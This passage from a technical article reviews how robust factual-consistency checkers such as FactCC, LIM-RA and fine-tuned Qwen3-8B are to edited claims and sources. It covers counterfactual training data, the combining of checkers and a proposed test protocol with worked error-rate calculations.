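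| Half | 54.2% | 52.0% |
| Half, plus perturbed examples | 58.1% | 19.0% |
| Half, plus reference summaries | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| Half, plus reference summaries and perturbed examples | 75.1% | 17.3% |

Training on reference summaries alone made FactCC accept nearly everything, including most of the falsified summaries. After training on perturbed examples as well, it accepted three quarters of the faithful summaries and only a sixth of the falsified ones.

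This is a large improvement, but every edit type in the test was also in the training data, so the results can't show whether the retrained FactCC would catch new types of error.

### LIM-RA

Wang and colleagues built LIM-RA, a successor to AlignScore. They first cleaned AlignScore's training data, for example by removing answers that were treated as wrong but were right, and kept about a tenth of it. They also replaced the underlying RoBERTa model with DeBERTa. They call the result LIM-A. LIM-RA is the same model trained with about 40,000 additional examples of altered names and numbers.

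To create altered claims, Wang and colleagues used software to find the names and quantities in supported claims. Mistral-7B then rewrote only the name or quantity, and a program put the new version back into the claim. They found that this worked better than asking the model to rewrite the whole claim. A claim with an altered name always counts as false, while one with a rewritten quantity can be true or false.

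The table gives ROC AUC in percent and the average time per example:

| Checker | Average over four benchmarks | Altered names | Altered numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 79.6 | 64.3 | 86.4 | 0.18 s |
| LIM-A | 82.3 | 64.0 | 88.0 | 0.29 s |
| LIM-RA | 83.1 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 0.29 s |

The synthetic examples added little on the benchmarks. LIM-RA's average is 3.5 points above AlignScore's, while LIM-A, trained without them, is 2.7 points above. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, AlignScore scored 83.2, the cleaned data and new model raised this to 86.0, and the synthetic examples raised it to 86.4.

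LIM-RA also corrects both AlignScore errors described earlier. It scores the claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.438 and the one with "2000 ft" at 0.862, so with a pass mark of 0.5, the first correctly fails and the second correctly passes.

However, Mistral made the test edits with the same procedure as the training edits. SummEdits, one of the four benchmarks, is a better test of new edits because a different language model inserted its errors. The synthetic examples raised the SummEdits score only from 84.4 to 84.6. Training on misspelt names may also make a checker too strict, which these tests don't measure. A checker that treats every changed letter as an error could reject a faithful summary because of a typing mistake or another accepted spelling of a foreign name.

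### Edits left out of training

To find out whether robustness carries over, a tester can leave one type of edit out of the training data and test on it. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* does this with six types of number edit. It fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on real claims that contain numbers, each with the evidence needed to judge it. The table shows the share of newly false claims that each version rejected, in percent:

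| Edit | No fine-tuning | Unedited claims only | All six types | The other five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number with "about" added | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Number replaced by a wrong range | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| Number replaced at random | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| Wrong number in another form ("six percent" for "3.5%") | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 | 62.0 |
| Value inverted | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 | 67.3 |
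| Digits replaced by "#" | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 13.4 |

Robustness carried over to the first three edits but only partly or not at all to the others. The failure on masked digits matters least, since summarizers rarely write "#" for a number. The result for inverted values comes from only 52 claims. The weak result on numbers written in another form is more worrying, because writers often switch between digits and words.

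Fine-tuning on unedited claims made the model far easier to fool than it was without fine-tuning. The model had probably learned to predict the verdict from a claim's topic and wording, which often works on the original data without comparing any numbers. Fine-tuning a checker on ordinary labelled data may therefore raise its benchmark score but make it easier to fool with small edits.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 74.0 percent of all the edited claims, mostly because it rejected few of those with masked digits (17 percent) or inverted values (39 percent). It rejected between 86 and 93 percent for each of the other four edits. Fine-tuning a small model on edits therefore gives a modest advantage over a strong general model on errors that a summarizer might plausibly make.

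Leaving meaning-preserving edits out of the training data can make a checker reject true claims. The model trained on all six types of edit accepted 89 percent of true claims with "about" added to the number. When the "about" edits were left out of training, it accepted 54 percent, less than the 81 percent with no fine-tuning. A model trained only on random replacements, which always make the claim false, accepted 18 percent of true claims in which a range had replaced the exact number. It had learned to treat any number that looked different from the one in the evidence as a sign that the claim was false.

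### Changes to the source

The same paper also tests checkers by changing the source and keeping the claim fixed. It uses pairs from VitaminC in which an edit to a Wikipedia sentence changed a number and reversed the verdict on the claim. A checker has to judge the claim correctly against both versions of the sentence. Qwen3-8B did so for 84.3 percent of 5,227 pairs without fine-tuning, but for only 54.5 percent after training on the six types of claim edit.

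The fine-tuned model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the edited claims but not for a claim that set a minimum. A prompt that described this mistake recovered only about half of the loss.

Training on VitaminC instead raised the result to 96.6 percent of pairs, but accuracy on the claim edits was only 80.9 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for the model trained on those edits. A model trained on both kinds of data got 97.2 percent of the VitaminC pairs and 98.2 percent of the claim edits right. Combining them therefore did not lower accuracy on either test, but neither kind of data could replace the other.

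Older studies also report conflicting results on how well such training generalizes. They often call the edited examples "counterfactual", meaning that a small change gives them a different label.

- *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that NLI models improved on the types of edit they had trained on but not reliably on others.
- *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust.
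- *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) found the opposite in question answering. Training on questions about a different person or thing also helped with questions that asked something different about the same one, and vice versa.
- *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) found that adding VitaminC's pairs improved accuracy on other adversarial test sets. It cost 0.42 points on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and nothing on MNLI.

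These results probably differ because online workers who rewrite sentences tend to make the same few changes, while VitaminC draws on many kinds of Wikipedia revisions.

### Training small judges on pairs

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) apply the most recent version of this idea to small LLM judges in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They start with responses labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as containing no hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another response to the same query that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair goes into the training data only if both comparisons agree with the intended labels. Qwen3-8B learns both to judge single responses and to pick the better one of a pair, but in use it judges only single responses.

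On the hallucination criterion, which uses data from HaluEval, training on single responses gave a macro-F1 of 94.9 percent, and adding the pairs raised it to 99.6. GPT-5.6 scored 87.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 91.0 without training. Adding the pairs raised the average score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4 percent.

The pairs also nearly doubled the training set for hallucination, from 792 examples to 1,538. Zangooei and colleagues don't compare this with adding the same number of ordinary labelled responses, so some of the gain may come from more data. They intend the two responses in each pair to differ only in whether they meet the criterion, but in the pair they print, the new response is a refusal that differs from the original in length, style and content. The training and test responses for each criterion come from the same dataset, and ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, so the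 judge may have learned to recognize their style. A test on number edits or reworded contradictions would show whether the judge compares the response with its source.

Other recent checkers also learn from synthetic data, but the evidence for them comes mainly from ordinary benchmarks. *FaithLens*, an 8-billion-parameter checker, is trained first on synthetic examples with explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and informative explanations. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks. Bai and colleagues trained checkers on 15,660 examples with planted errors, but the checkers' advantage was mostly limited to planted errors.

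### Combining checkers

A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 10 percent of supported ones, and a developer rejects a claim if either checker does. If a and b are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of unsupported claims that both accept is

P(both miss) = ab + ρ · √[a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)]

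If two checkers each have a false acceptance rate of 20 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent, accepting a text only when both approve it lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections. The rates become 4 and 19 percent if the checkers' mistakes are independent, and 12 and 14.5 percent if all their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. If the checkers make identical mistakes, adding the second changes neither rate.

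Chen and Eger combined scores instead of verdicts. They rescaled an NLI score N and another method's score M to the range from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average:

combined score = w · N + (1 − w) · M

For summaries, w = 0.8 worked best. The combined scores typically improved on the other methods alone by 25 to 30 percent, both in agreement with human ratings and on the MENLI test of reworded truths against false near-copies. A developer who already uses an NLI model should expect a much smaller gain, because the combined score at that weight is mostly the NLI score. The NLI model alone was among the best in Chen and Eger's overall ranking for summaries.

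They also found that combining BERTScore with other standard methods barely improved agreement with human ratings and often reduced robustness. Adding an NLI score helped more, probably because it responds to contradictions that similarity scores miss. Similarity scores are better at detecting typing and grammar mistakes, but these rarely affect factual consistency.

Even checkers with different designs can share a weakness. For example, Ramprasad and Wallace's empty fillers would also raise the average of the scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding an LLM judge that scores the whole text would be a better defence than adding a fifth checker that averages over sentences.

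More recently, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a language model read the source, the question and a finished answer without writing anything. A simple classifier, called a probe, used the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading the answer, to predict whether the answer contained unsupported material. They averaged this prediction with the score of a detector trained to mark unsupported words. On 2,700 answers from the benchmark RAGTruth, the detector alone had a ROC AUC of 86.4 percent, the best probe 89.4 and the combination 92.4. The probe's advantage over the detector was largest on summaries, at 83.8 versus 74.6 percent. Running both takes about 0.2 seconds per answer, compared with 0.08 for the detector alone.

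The two methods make somewhat different mistakes, but these tests don't use controlled edits, so they don't show whether combining the methods makes a checker harder to fool. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied the probes to HaluEval's summaries without retraining, the ROC AUC was only 64 to 70 percent. A checker can therefore do poorly on a new dataset even when nobody is trying to fool it.

### A test protocol

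A useful test of any repair includes a text that should pass for every type of text that should fail. For the library story, the test could look like this:

| Change | Should fail | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The library will cost $21 million | The library will cost 12 million dollars |
| Name | Peter Long backed the plan | Mayor Adams backed the plan |
| Negation | The library will not cost $12 million | The council did not reject the library |
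| New words | Local politicians threw out the idea of somewhere to borrow books | Local politicians gave the go-ahead for somewhere to borrow books |
| Source | "$12 million" in the summary, after the source changes to $21 million | "$12 million" in the summary, after the source changes the starting month |
| Padding | A summary with the wrong cost, plus two copied sentences | A summary with the right cost, plus two copied sentences |

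The test then has five steps:

1. **Choose realistic texts.** Start with sources and generated texts like those the checker will judge, and have people confirm that each source supports its text.
2. **Hold out some edit types.** Keep at least two of them out of the training data, the prompt examples and the choice of pass mark. Use a different program or language model to make the test edits, so that the checker can't succeed by recognizing the style of its training edits.
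3. **Check the labels.** Two people label each edited text without knowing which label the editor intended, and the tester sets aside the ambiguous cases. Faulty labels can change a ranking, as Seo and colleagues showed.
4. **Report both error rates.** Fix the pass mark on unedited texts, then give the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for every edit type, before and after the repair. A single average could hide a checker that catches every wrong number by rejecting every number written in a new form.
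5. **Add natural errors.** Run the same checker, at the same pass mark, on human-labelled mistakes from real text generators.

About 200 texts of each kind per edit type are enough to find large weaknesses. If a checker accepts 20 of 200 false claims, its actual false-acceptance rate is probably between 7 and 15 percent. Distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from 8 percent would take several thousand texts.
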